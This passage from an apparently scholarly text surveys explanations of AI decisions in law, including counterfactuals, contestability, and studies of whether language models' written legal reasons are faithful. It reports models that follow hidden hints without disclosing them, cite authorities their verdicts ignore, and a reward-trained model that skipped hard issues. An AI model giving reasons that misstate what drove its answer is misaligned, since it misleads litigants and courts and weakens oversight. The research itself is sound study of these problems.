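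At first, all eight judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real changes to the defendant's record. Once they understood the changes were hypothetical, they generally ignored them, and the counterfactuals did not alter their decisions. Yacoby and colleagues suggest that legal training explains this. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. A counterfactual about a criminal record describes a different past, which the defendant can no longer choose.

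### Changing facts in the text of a case

A fact is harder to change in a judgment than in a table because it may appear in many sentences instead of one cell. To test whether a nine-year wait led a classifier to predict a violation, a researcher could change "nine years" to "nine months", but the hearing dates and the applicant's complaints about the delay would contradict the new figure. Deleting the passages avoids contradictions but leaves gaps that may themselves affect the prediction. The Swiss test described earlier avoided most of these problems because it only replaced a court's name.

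Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, show that legally valid edits are hard to produce. They used a language model to rewrite the facts of 20,055 Chinese criminal cases so that the charge no longer held. Each edit was meant to change only one decisive condition, for example by making the act self-defence. After automated checks and review by people trained in criminal law, 11,478 pairs of original and edited cases (57%) remained. The reviewers rejected an edit if another act in the case still established the charge, if the new facts contradicted the old ones, or if it required rewriting much of the case. The two reviewers disagreed on 12% of the 12,564 pairs that passed the automated checks.

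An edit can also leave traces that a model learns to recognise. Wang and colleagues trained two small open models on these pairs, and both distinguished established from unestablished charges with F1 scores of about 99%. But on cases from other collections, where essential evidence was missing, they still found the charge established 94% to 97% of the time. The researchers consider this consistent with the models having learned shortcuts from how the pairs were made.

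When a prediction changes after an edit to a fact in a case, the cause may be the wording of the edit rather than the change in the fact. One way to check is to express the same change in several ways, and to test other edits of similar length that change nothing of legal importance. If the prediction also changes after these legally unimportant edits, we learn little from the counterfactual about the effect of the fact.

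### Three kinds of wrong decision

Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims at a better decision next time, from contesting a decision already made. Recourse assumes that the original decision was acceptable and that both sides cooperate, whereas they are opponents when a decision is contested. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

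The two purposes usually need different counterfactuals. In Górski's example, the applicant can't become younger, but can use the age threshold to argue that the model discriminates. Huang and Grote go through three kinds of wrong decision:

- **Discrimination.** Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, lost out on low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. To sue, he needed to know that he would have got an interview with better test results. He also had to show that his illness caused the results and had no bearing on the work.
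- **A pattern that does not fit the person.** In an invented example, a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan patient, and would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much of it. The counterfactual reveals the pattern, but it takes medical knowledge to see why it doesn't apply.
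- **Wrong data or a wrong calculation.** A bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts is out of date. A counterfactual that states the required ratio of debt to income would reveal the error if the applicant's true ratio already meets it. The bank may happen to provide a different counterfactual, so it is simpler to let applicants check their records.

Counterfactuals can therefore help with all three, but only if the person gets the right one, and the decision maker may have an interest in withholding it. Discrimination can also depend on a combination of attributes. A model might reject a woman of colour even if we change only her race or only her sex, but accept her if we change both. With ten suspect yes/no attributes, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

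### Letting people run their own queries

Huang and Grote propose letting people change their own data and rerun the model a limited number of times. A case worker with legal, technical and subject knowledge would help them decide what to try. The limit is meant to stop people from reconstructing the model or inferring private data, which unlimited queries could allow. Huang and Grote argue for the proposal without testing it, but we can try it on the detention model by giving the defendant three queries, one for each fact.

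The answers are "release" without the pending charge, "release" without the failure to appear, and "detain" if the defendant is 25 or over. The defendant now has both tied explanations, whichever one the authority would have preferred to show. If the court raises the threshold to 0.75, as in the earlier example of the full jail, the third answer becomes "release". All three changes are then equally short, so an authority that provides only one could leave out age, but the defendant's own queries would reveal its effect.

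The queries also help with the other kinds of error. If the prosecutor dropped the charge last week, the first query shows that the outdated record changed the advice. Printing the three recorded facts would have revealed the mistake more easily, but Wachter and colleagues note that some organisations hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and then it helps to know which ones matter. If the defendant missed court because of a stay in hospital, the second query shows that the absence was decisive, so the reason for it is worth explaining to the judge. One judge in the study by Yacoby and colleagues saw a similar use for counterfactuals when an old failure to appear no longer reflects how a person lives.

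However, if we know that each fact can only raise the score, the same three answers reveal the model's entire decision rule, because they determine its advice for all eight possible defendants. Whoever runs a small model therefore can't keep it secret while answering the defendant's most useful questions. This objection is weak for a court, which has little reason to keep such a rule secret, but a private lender would probably take it seriously.

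The limit on queries becomes the problem when the model is large. If all 137 COMPAS items were yes/no questions, there would be 137 ways to change one answer and 9,316 ways to change two. A defendant with ten queries would need to choose them well, and so would depend heavily on the case worker, who is also the proposal's main expense.

Counterfactual explanations can vary only the inputs that the model receives. Since COMPAS doesn't ask about race, a Black defendant cannot use one to find out what score an otherwise identical white defendant would have got. The defendant could change answers that may stand in for race, but would first have to guess which ones to change. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant who learns that the model would have accepted him if he were white, but this explanation is possible only if the model receives his race as an input. A developer who removes race from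 the inputs prevents such explanations but may not remove the discrimination.

Huang and Grote also assume that the decision is fully automated, and leave aside cases where a person has the final say, as a judge usually does in bail decisions. A defendant could prove that the system's advice to detain rested on a mistake, and the judge could reply that the advice made no difference.

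## Written reasons from language models

The reader of a counterfactual has to work out what the change means in law. A language model can instead write reasons in the form a court uses, with facts, articles, precedents and a conclusion. The way the model produces text does not guarantee that these reasons describe how it reached its verdict, even though they read as if they do.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

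A language model chooses each token by running a calculation on everything before it, including the instructions, the case file and what the model has already written.

If a language model writes its verdict before its reasons, as in the Shenzhen system, the reasons cannot have produced the verdict. Once the model has written "violation", that word becomes part of its input, and the most likely continuation is an argument for a violation, regardless of what led the model to that verdict.

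Reasoning text that comes before the answer is called a chain of thought. It becomes part of the input for the verdict, so it can influence the verdict. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from the prompt $P$ to the answer $A$, one through the chain of thought $C$ and one around it:

$$P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad P \rightarrow A$$

The second route exists because the case file is still in the input when the model reaches the verdict. In the case of the nine-year wait, a model could write three sentences about the delay and then predict a violation because the respondent state often loses. To test for this, we could keep the file the same, change "nine years is unreasonable" in the reasons to "nine years is reasonable in so complex a case", and let the model write the verdict again. If the verdict stays the same, the original sentence probably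 had little influence on it.

Written reasons can be an unfaithful explanation even when the verdict depends entirely on them. For example, the name of the state may have led the model to argue for a violation without the reasons mentioning it. Editing the reasons would not reveal this influence, but changing the state's name in the file would.

### Tests with hints

In the first general tests, researchers asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switched to C, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the professor.

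Turpin and colleagues in 2023, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influence their answers. The Anthropic study used reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), both studies found that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it. The Anthropic study used six kinds of hint, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that models disclosed them well under 20% of the time. Training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness at first but soon stopped helping.

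Other work suggests that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. A model that has to add up twelve heads of damages probably can't do so without writing down the steps. But the LEGAL-BERT classifiers described earlier predict violations moderately well without writing reasons, so a much larger model can presumably guess many yes/no verdicts directly from the file. Research from 2026 also describes "performative" reasoning, where a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

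Newer reasoning models still leave influences out of their written reasoning, and how often they do so depends on how explicit the influence is and where it comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) tested 15 of these models with cues that someone preferred one side of a question. The cue was either explicit or implicit, and appeared either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned. Among the answers that followed the cue, the researchers counted how many chains of thought stated the decision to tailor the answer to it. For every model, this rate was lower for implicit cues than explicit ones, and lower for cues from tools than from the user.

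Models are least likely to disclose a cue when it is implicit and comes from a tool. This is a problem for legal drafting systems that retrieve documents, because a retrieved memo might hint that the presiding judge leans towards the claimant.

### Swapping the legal authority

Legal reasons raise the more specific question of whether the verdict depends on the article or precedent they cite. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited But Not Consulted*, tested this on seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with a verdict in a fixed format. Then they kept the facts the same, swapped the authority and ran the model again. The table shows the main swap on each of four benchmarks and the range of results across models, with about 30 cases per model.

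| Benchmark | Question | Authority after the swap | Verdict changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECHR (Strasbourg cases) | Did the state violate Article 8, on private and family life? | Article 3, on torture and inhuman treatment | 31.0–58.6% |
| SCOTUS (US Supreme Court cases) | Is the case about criminal procedure? | Economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI (confidentiality agreements) | Does the agreement contain a clause on notice of compelled disclosure? | A clause against solicitation | 43.3–50.0% |
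| CaseHOLD (excerpts from US decisions) | Which of five holdings fits the gap in the excerpt? | The cited precedent, renamed "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. The models were told to name an authority, which partly explains the high rates, so these rates don't measure how often models would cite the right one unprompted.

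The gap between SCOTUS and ECHR cases remained in both a larger model and one trained for legal reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdict in 76.7% of the SCOTUS cases but 40.0% of the ECHR cases. A reconstruction of Legal-Δ-14B, the model trained for legal reasoning, had rates of 70.0% and 33.3%.

The researchers also wanted to know when each verdict formed. They read it from the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token on the way to choosing the next one:

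1. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, take the hidden state $h_t$ and pass it through the model's own output layer. This gives a probability for every possible next token, $P_t = \text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{LN}(h_t))$, where LN rescales the numbers and $W_U$ is the output layer's matrix.
2. Compare the probabilities of the possible verdicts, such as YES and NO. The ECHR verdicts take several tokens, so for those cases the researchers sorted the 200 likeliest next tokens into words that suggest a violation and words that suggest none. They then corrected for how often each group turns up anyway.
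3. Record a verdict only if its score is at least 1.5 times that of the runner-up.
4. Find the earliest sentence from which the recorded verdict stays the same until the end. This is the point of commitment.

Suppose an answer has five sentences. The first gives no clear verdict, the second gives YES, and the last three give NO. The model committed to NO at the third sentence. If it named the authority only in the first sentence, it did not mention the authority again once the verdict had settled.

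In the ECHR cases, no model committed before it first named the authority. Almost no other result was possible, because the models usually named the authority in their opening sentence and the readings began only at the end of that sentence.

After commitment, the models named the authority again in 20% to 70% of ECHR cases, depending on the model. Repeating the name was a poor guide to whether the authority affected the verdict. On SCOTUS, Qwen3-14B named the authority again in every case but had the lowest rate of changed verdicts, at 30.0%. Legal-Δ-14B never named it again and changed 70.0% of its verdicts.

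The readings are indirect because, at the end of a sentence, the model is usually about to write another sentence rather than its verdict. They can suggest when a verdict formed but not what caused it. To learn the cause, the researchers would have to alter the model's internal representation of the authority midway through the reasoning, which they suggest as a next step.

### When an unchanged verdict is proper

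A careful lawyer would often reach the same verdict after these swaps too. On CaseHOLD, renaming the precedent doesn't change the right answer, since the rest of the excerpt and the five options stay the same. A perfect model would therefore change its answer 0% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the excerpt may make the citation redundant. The CaseHOLD figures, the lowest in the study, are therefore not evidence of a fault.

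On the other three benchmarks, the swap changes the question but not always the correct answer. If prison staff read a detainee's medical letters, for example, the detainee may win under Article 8 but lose under Article 3. The correct answer is "no violation" for both articles if the state violated neither.

In the ContractNLI sample, the right answers differ for only 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would change its answer in 40% of cases. The models changed theirs slightly too often, in 43% to 50% of cases. Qwen3-8B, for example, changed 8 of the 12 answers that should have changed and 5 of the 18 that should not have.

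The more useful figures come from cases where the right answers differ, because there a perfect model would change its verdict every time. Sadhu and colleagues drew such samples for five of the general-purpose models:

| Model | ECHR | SCOTUS | ContractNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
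| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

In these cases, an unchanged verdict means that one of the two answers is wrong, but the model may have considered the authority and misapplied it. If a model answers each question correctly 77% of the time, with independent errors, its two answers will differ when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in roughly 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65% of cases. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B were 77% accurate on ContractNLI and each changed 66.7% of their answers, so ordinary mistakes can explain these results.

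They explain the ECHR results less well. Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 89% there, so we would expect its verdict to change in about 80% of cases, but it changed in only 48%. All ten ECHR and SCOTUS figures are lower than this calculation predicts. The calculation assumes that the models are equally accurate on both questions, which may not be true, and with about 30 cases per figure, any one figure could be off by almost 20 percentage points.

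A changed verdict is not always a sign of dependence either. Rewording the ECHR question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues also tried replacing the second article with a made-up authority, and 10% to 52% of verdicts changed. For both Qwen models, the made-up authority changed more verdicts than Article 3 did. They treat this as an unresolved problem, but some of the changes may be correct. A state can't violate an article that doesn't exist, so a model that found violations of Article 8 in half of the cases should change its verdict in that half.

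The ECHR column is therefore the strongest evidence that models cite an authority without depending on it. The SCOTUS column supports the same conclusion, but its "authorities" are subject categories, which no court would cite as a ground for its decision. The models are also small by current standards, and the rates may not hold for the larger ones that courts are likely to use.

### Judges, students and GPT-4o

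Researchers can also test stated reasons by systematically varying the facts and law of a case, measuring which changes affect the decisions, and comparing the results with the reasons given. This works for people as well as models. In 2016, Spamann and Klöhn used this method with 31 US federal judges, who each decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the main legal issue was whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at the crimes.

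The experiment had four versions. The precedent in the file either required specific direction, which supported reversing the conviction, or did not, which supported upholding it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His later conduct should have been legally irrelevant, although a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence about his state of mind. Spamann and Klöhn later repeated the experiment with 91 law students.

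In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. They ran each version of the appeal 25 times with different random seeds, each time asking for a decision and a paragraph of reasons. The precedent and the trial judgment were too long for the model's input limit, so GPT-4o worked from its own summaries of them.

The first two columns of results below show how many percentage points each change added to the rate of upheld convictions, as calculated from their linear regression. The other columns show how often the written reasons mentioned each ground.

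| Group | Precedent supports reversal | Unsympathetic defendant | Mention precedent | Mention statute | Mention policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges | +15 | +35 | 61% | 34% | 16% |
| Students | −32 | +1 | 63% | 46% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | −22 | −6 | 99% | 76% | 0% |

The judges' +15 is in the wrong direction but not statistically distinguishable from zero. Most judges cited precedent, although it had no detectable effect on their decisions as a group. None mentioned sympathy, which had a large effect. GPT-4o's reasons matched its behaviour much better because it nearly always cited precedent and followed it. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while 91% of the students and 40% of the judges did so.

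This comparison uses group averages, so it cannot show what influenced any particular judge. The 31 judges are a small sample, and the 100 runs of GPT-4o are repeated draws from one model rather than the views of 100 decision-makers.

GPT-4o's reasons also stopped matching its behaviour when the instructions changed. In one variation, Posner and Saran told the model that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The effect of precedent disappeared, and sympathy had no significant effect either. But 89% of the written reasons still referred to precedent, so a reader who saw only the reasons could not have known that precedent no longer affected the decisions.

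In another variation, GPT-4o took the role of a legal scholar evaluating the trial court's decision. It now agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, and its reasons never mentioned this. Posner and Saran think the variation brought GPT-4o closer to the judges because both were sensitive to sympathy. However, the effect they report for GPT-4o is the opposite of the effect for the judges, who were harsher on the unsympathetic defendant.

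They also asked GPT-4o to apply five legal philosophies, one at a time, to the version with the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction. It upheld the conviction every time. As a formalist, who applies the rules as written, it gave technical legal reasons. As a realist, who also considers consequences, it gave policy reasons. We would expect this if the model fitted its reasons to an outcome that was already settled, although the conviction may be defensible under all five philosophies.

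Newer models are less predictable. Posner and Saran ran four of them on the full documents at two settings each, and sympathy had an effect in four of the eight runs, once in the opposite direction. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of the legal arguments could sway every major AI model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News. A better argument should persuade a judge, but if the same claim wins only when a skilled lawyer presents it, the model's written reasons will probably attribute the result to the law and conceal the effect of the lawyer's skill.

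### What expert ratings measure

Most studies of generated legal reasons measure their quality, not their faithfulness. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) presents a system that predicts and explains the outcomes of Indian appeals. Three practising advocates rated 25 of its explanations from each of four language models on scales from 1 to 5. GPT-4o mini's explanations averaged 4.57 for clarity, 4.37 for usefulness and 4.96 for linking, which is how well an explanation connects the facts and legal reasoning to the predicted outcome.

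A good justification raises the linking score, and the system is designed to write one. The system first determines the outcome, then gives it to the language model with an instruction to explain it. It also extracts the court's own rulings from the case document, so it has less to predict than the name suggests.

A near-perfect linking score does not indicate that the prediction is right. With GPT-4o mini, the system predicted the wrong outcome in almost one case in five. If the 25 rated explanations were typical, about five of them supported a wrong outcome, and those must also have scored close to 5 for the average to reach 4.96. Mistral-7B made worse predictions than Llama-3.1-8B on both datasets, but the advocates rated its explanations higher on all three scales.

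Experts are stricter when they grade how models apply the law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment, which the exam's official jury graded. The pass mark was 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and the Polish model Bielik 8. All three scored zero for their use of legal provisions. However, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 7 out of 10 for language, and the texts at first looked legally sound to the jury.

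Karp and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the official criteria and the correct legal analysis and had it grade the same judgments. It gave them 88, 90 and 85 points, including 28 out of 30 for legal provisions in each case. The jury's scores show that the reasons were legally poor, but not whether they were faithful. If a model relied on a nonexistent provision and cited it, its explanation would be faithful despite the serious legal error.

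These models date from 2025, and the results depend heavily on the task. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes a study in which 16 professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who had written them. In nearly 3,000 comparisons, they preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. However, answering a question about contract law is easier than writing a full judgment, and the study measured the quality of the answers without testing their faithfulness.

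Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, replace the overall impression with a checklist for each case. They used a language model to turn about 24,000 Korean judgments into trees of issues. In one, a family claims on an insurance policy after a death. The claim depends on whether the policy covers the death, which in turn depends on whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. If a tree has $N$ issues below the main claim, a model's reasoning scores

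$$5 \times [\text{correct final order}] + 2 \times \frac{\text{issues covered}}{N} + 3 \times \frac{\text{issues decided correctly}}{N}$$

An answer gets 5 points if it predicts the court's order correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In a case with four issues, an answer that predicts the right order, covers three issues and decides two of them correctly scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8 out of 10. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 12 models, with an average of 5.71.

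Detailed checklists also made the grading more reliable. Two groups of lawyers who scored 44 answers had an agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The stronger commercial models' agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74, far better than GPT-4o's performance on the Polish judgments. But the one model that Lee and colleagues examined in detail was also too generous.

The score measures how well the reasoning matches the court's judgment, not whether the reasoning produced the model's prediction. Lee and colleagues found that models were less likely to decide a higher-level issue correctly when they had missed or misjudged the issues below it. We would expect this if the written steps affected the models' decisions, but a difficult case could also cause errors at both levels.

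Lee and colleagues then used the score as a reward to train a small model, Gemma-3-4B. The model predicted more orders correctly and decided more issues correctly, but it covered fewer of the issues in each case. They suggest that it learned to avoid the subtler issues, because a wrong answer on one tends to make the conclusions that depend on it wrong too. If so, its written reasons would be most likely to omit the most disputable points in a case.

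## What an explanation can show about a model's actual reasons

The authority swaps showed that a language model can name an article of law without its verdict depending on that article. Before asking what the verdict did depend on, we have to decide whether "the model's reasons" means the facts in the input that change the output, the steps inside the model, or a legal ground that the model applies. The table applies each meaning to the nine-year wait and shows which evidence bears on that meaning.

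| Meaning of "reasons" | Example | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input facts | The prediction changes if nine years becomes nine months | Change the input and run the model again |
| Internal steps | The model represents the delay internally and uses this to reach its verdict | Alter the representation partway through a run |
| Legal grounds | The model applies the rule that proceedings must take a reasonable time | Test many cases in which only this rule decides the outcome |

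A model can respond to the delay without applying the legal rule. For example, it might predict a violation whenever a long period appears in the text, even if that period is a nine-year prison sentence. No test of the model can show whether the rule itself is good law.

Most of the methods so far explain which input facts mattered in one case. Readers of these explanations usually want to infer more, such as how the model would treat a slightly different applicant.

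### What one explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, work out when such inferences are safe. The reader knows what type of model is in use, written as a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible models, and sees the prediction of the actual model $f$ for the case $x_0$. An explanation $\mathcal{E}$ then narrows down which model it could be:

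$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains every model that makes the same prediction for this case, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ only those that would also get the same explanation. (If a method allows several explanations, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains every model for which the given one would be true.)

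The invented detention model uses three yes/no facts, which allow 256 possible decision rules. Of these, 128 detain the defendant to whom all three facts apply, and 64 of those also fit the counterfactual "release if there were no pending charge". If the defendant also knows that none of the three facts ever counts in favour of release, only 19 rules fit the advice, and 5 of those fit the counterfactual. All five release everyone without a pending charge, so the counterfactual then determines the advice for half of the eight possible defendants.

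Ruling out some models is not enough, because the remaining ones may still allow any prediction in the cases the reader cares about. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative if it can restrict the predictions on a random sample $S$ of inputs:

$$\Pr_S\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

Here $|_S$ means we look only at the predictions for inputs in $S$. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative.

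The lender refused a borrower with an income of £30,000 and would have approved one of £45,000. If its model can be any function of income, however complex, this explanation does not narrow down the model's decisions on a thousand other applicants drawn at random. For any set of decisions on those applicants, some model makes them and still fits both the refusal and the counterfactual. Such a model could approve at £45,000 and refuse at £44,999 and £45,001. The explanation rules out every model that refuses at exactly £45,000, but the remaining models allow the same predictions for the thousand applicants as the refusal alone did.

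In this argument, income is continuous, so nobody else earns exactly £45,000. Real salaries are often round numbers, but two applicants rarely match on every fact when a lender records dozens of them. Such matches are common in the detention model, which is why the counterfactual was informative there.

Further knowledge about the lender's model would make the same counterfactual informative:

- If the model has a single income threshold, the threshold lies between £30,000 and £45,000. Everyone above £45,000 gets the loan and everyone below £30,000 doesn't.
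- If the lender reports the score at £45,000, and the score can change only slowly with income, nearby incomes get the same decision. With a score 0.2 above the cut-off and a change of at most 0.1 per £1,000, the model approves everyone between £43,000 and £47,000.
- If the lender guarantees that no smaller change would have been enough, the model refuses everyone between £15,000 and £45,000. The usual search methods give no such guarantee.

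The main theorems follow the same pattern for other methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on the gradient's size | A function whose gradient is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
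| Anchor with 100% precision | – | A tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The result for SHAP holds even if the model adds up a separate effect for each fact. For such a model, SHAP reports each effect exactly, relative to its average. A borrower who learns that an income of £30,000 lowered the score by 0.12 still can't be certain how an income of £31,000 would affect it, because the effect of income may jump at any point.

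Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. For anchors, this requires that the rules don't overlap. The results also hold when the provider is honest. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems covered only certain saliency scores, but these results give reason to doubt anchors and counterfactuals too.

However, the results sound more damaging than they are, because the definition requires certainty. Suppose an anchor for refusal is an income below £20,000, with a precision of 95%, meaning that the model refuses 95% of such applicants. If we draw 20 of them at random, the chance that the model approved them all is $0.05^{20}$, effectively zero. The anchor still counts as uninformative, because for any 20 such applicants, some model compatible with the anchor approves them all. Günther and colleagues leave to future work both conclusions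 that hold with high probability and models that process text. They also regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful. In practice, a lender should publish a limit on the model's complexity with the explanation.

### Networks trained on known legal rules

Whether a model applies a legal rule is easier to test when we know the rule behind the data. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, generated cases from fixed rules, trained small neural networks on them, and checked which rules the networks had learned. One set of rules comes from a 1993 study by Bench-Capon. A pensioner can claim the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital if six conditions hold:

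- the pensioner is at least 60 (women) or 65 (men)
- the pensioner paid at least four of the last five contributions
- the patient is the pensioner's spouse
- the pensioner is not absent from the UK
- the pensioner's capital is below £3,000
- the pensioner lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient

Each case also contained 52 irrelevant facts. To test a single rule, the researchers built cases that met the other five conditions, so only this rule decided the outcome. The table shows the accuracy of the simplest network.

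| Training data | Ordinary cases | Age rule | Distance rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 cases, refusals fail one condition | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases, refusals fail one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that was right 99% of the time had learned almost nothing about age or distance. On the age cases, it scored lower than the 57.5% it would have got by always answering "not eligible". The network could do well in ordinary training without learning these rules, because the refused applicants failed about four conditions on average. A model that applies only four of the six conditions can reach 98.95% accuracy on such data.

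The networks learned far better when every refused applicant in the training data failed exactly one condition. But anyone constructing such data must already know the rules, and a program like the one for the Nationality Act could then apply them directly.

Steging and colleagues found the same problem with a real law, the Dutch rules on when a person must pay for damage. They expressed the rules with ten yes/no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all of these cases had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Networks trained on 500 examples, which covered about 35% of the possible cases, were still 98% to 99% accurate on ordinary test cases. Yet they largely ignored imputability, the requirement that the act can be attributed to the person, for example because they were at fault.

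The researchers report that a network wrongly imposed a duty to pay in 87.5% of the cases where only imputability was missing. Their accuracy figures for the same test, 91% to 94%, imply a lower share, between about half and three quarters. Even at the lower share, such a network would make many people pay for damage that the law does not attribute to them.

Ordinary accuracy hides this because imputability alone decides only 16 of the 912 possible cases without a duty to pay. A training set of 500 would contain about four of these 16, and a network that ignored imputability would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on the ordinary test.

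In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij then asked whether SHAP and LIME would reveal the faulty reasoning in the welfare networks. SHAP revealed it in the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Gender and type of patient were missing from the twenty facts SHAP ranked most important, and distance scored no higher than the irrelevant facts.

The network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases got only 64% of the distance cases right. It used distance and type of patient, but had not learned that a long distance counts against a claimant whose spouse is staying in hospital and in favour of one whose spouse is an out-patient. SHAP still gave both facts high scores, so a lawyer who compared the chart with the statute would have been satisfied, and the LIME explanations did not contradict SHAP's. A chart that lists the legally relevant facts is therefore weak evidence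 that a model applies the law.

These were small networks on artificial tables, so the error rates are weak evidence about current language models, but the method is more applicable to them. A court considering a system could ask lawyers to write cases in which a single legal condition decides the outcome, then measure the system's accuracy on those cases. This directly tests whether the system applies the rule correctly, without any explanation method. Such cases are hard to write as realistic text, as the attempt to edit Chinese criminal cases showed.

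### Looking inside language models

For the internal steps, researchers have to examine or alter the model itself. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, did this with seven open models on multiple-choice questions about Chinese, US and Swiss law, and on four tasks outside law. They scored each neuron, one of the small units that make up the network, by

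$$A_i = h_i \cdot \frac{\partial P(y|x)}{\partial h_i}$$

where $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and $P(y|x)$ the probability of the target answer. The score estimates how far that probability would fall if the neuron were switched off. They then switched off the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores for a task.

On the US questions, where the model must choose the correct holding from five options, switching off selected neurons cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 70.8% to 0.2%. Switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 71.0%. Neurons that mattered for one legal task often mattered for the others too, which Onami and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has legal components shared across jurisdictions.

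That interpretation goes further than the data support. Guessing among five options gives 20%, and all seven models ended up below this. A model that had lost only its knowledge of US law should still score about 20% by guessing, so these models had probably stopped giving usable answers. The control was also less stable than the example suggests, since switching off random neurons raised GPT-OSS-20B from 20.0% to 46.6% on the same questions. Even without these problems, the result would show a litigant where in the network the processing happens, but not which legal ground the model applied.

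The question in the title of *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) is closer to what a lawyer wants to know. One way to answer it is probing, which tests whether a concept such as unreasonable delay can be read from a model's internal numbers. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that probing finds only correlations, and recommends activation patching for claims about causes. With the nine-year wait, patching would work like this:

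1. Run the model on the original file, and save its internal numbers.
2. Run it on a version that says nine months, where it predicts no violation.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace some of the internal numbers with the saved ones.
4. If the prediction changes to a violation, the replaced numbers carried the effect of the delay.

The concept erasure test on Strasbourg cases was a simpler intervention of this kind. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results depend on the pair of texts, on how much of the network is replaced at once and on how researchers measure the change. Patching shows that a component contributed in one set-up, which is much less than a full account of the model's reasoning. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a litigant facing a proprietary system won't have.

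### When the explainer has something to hide

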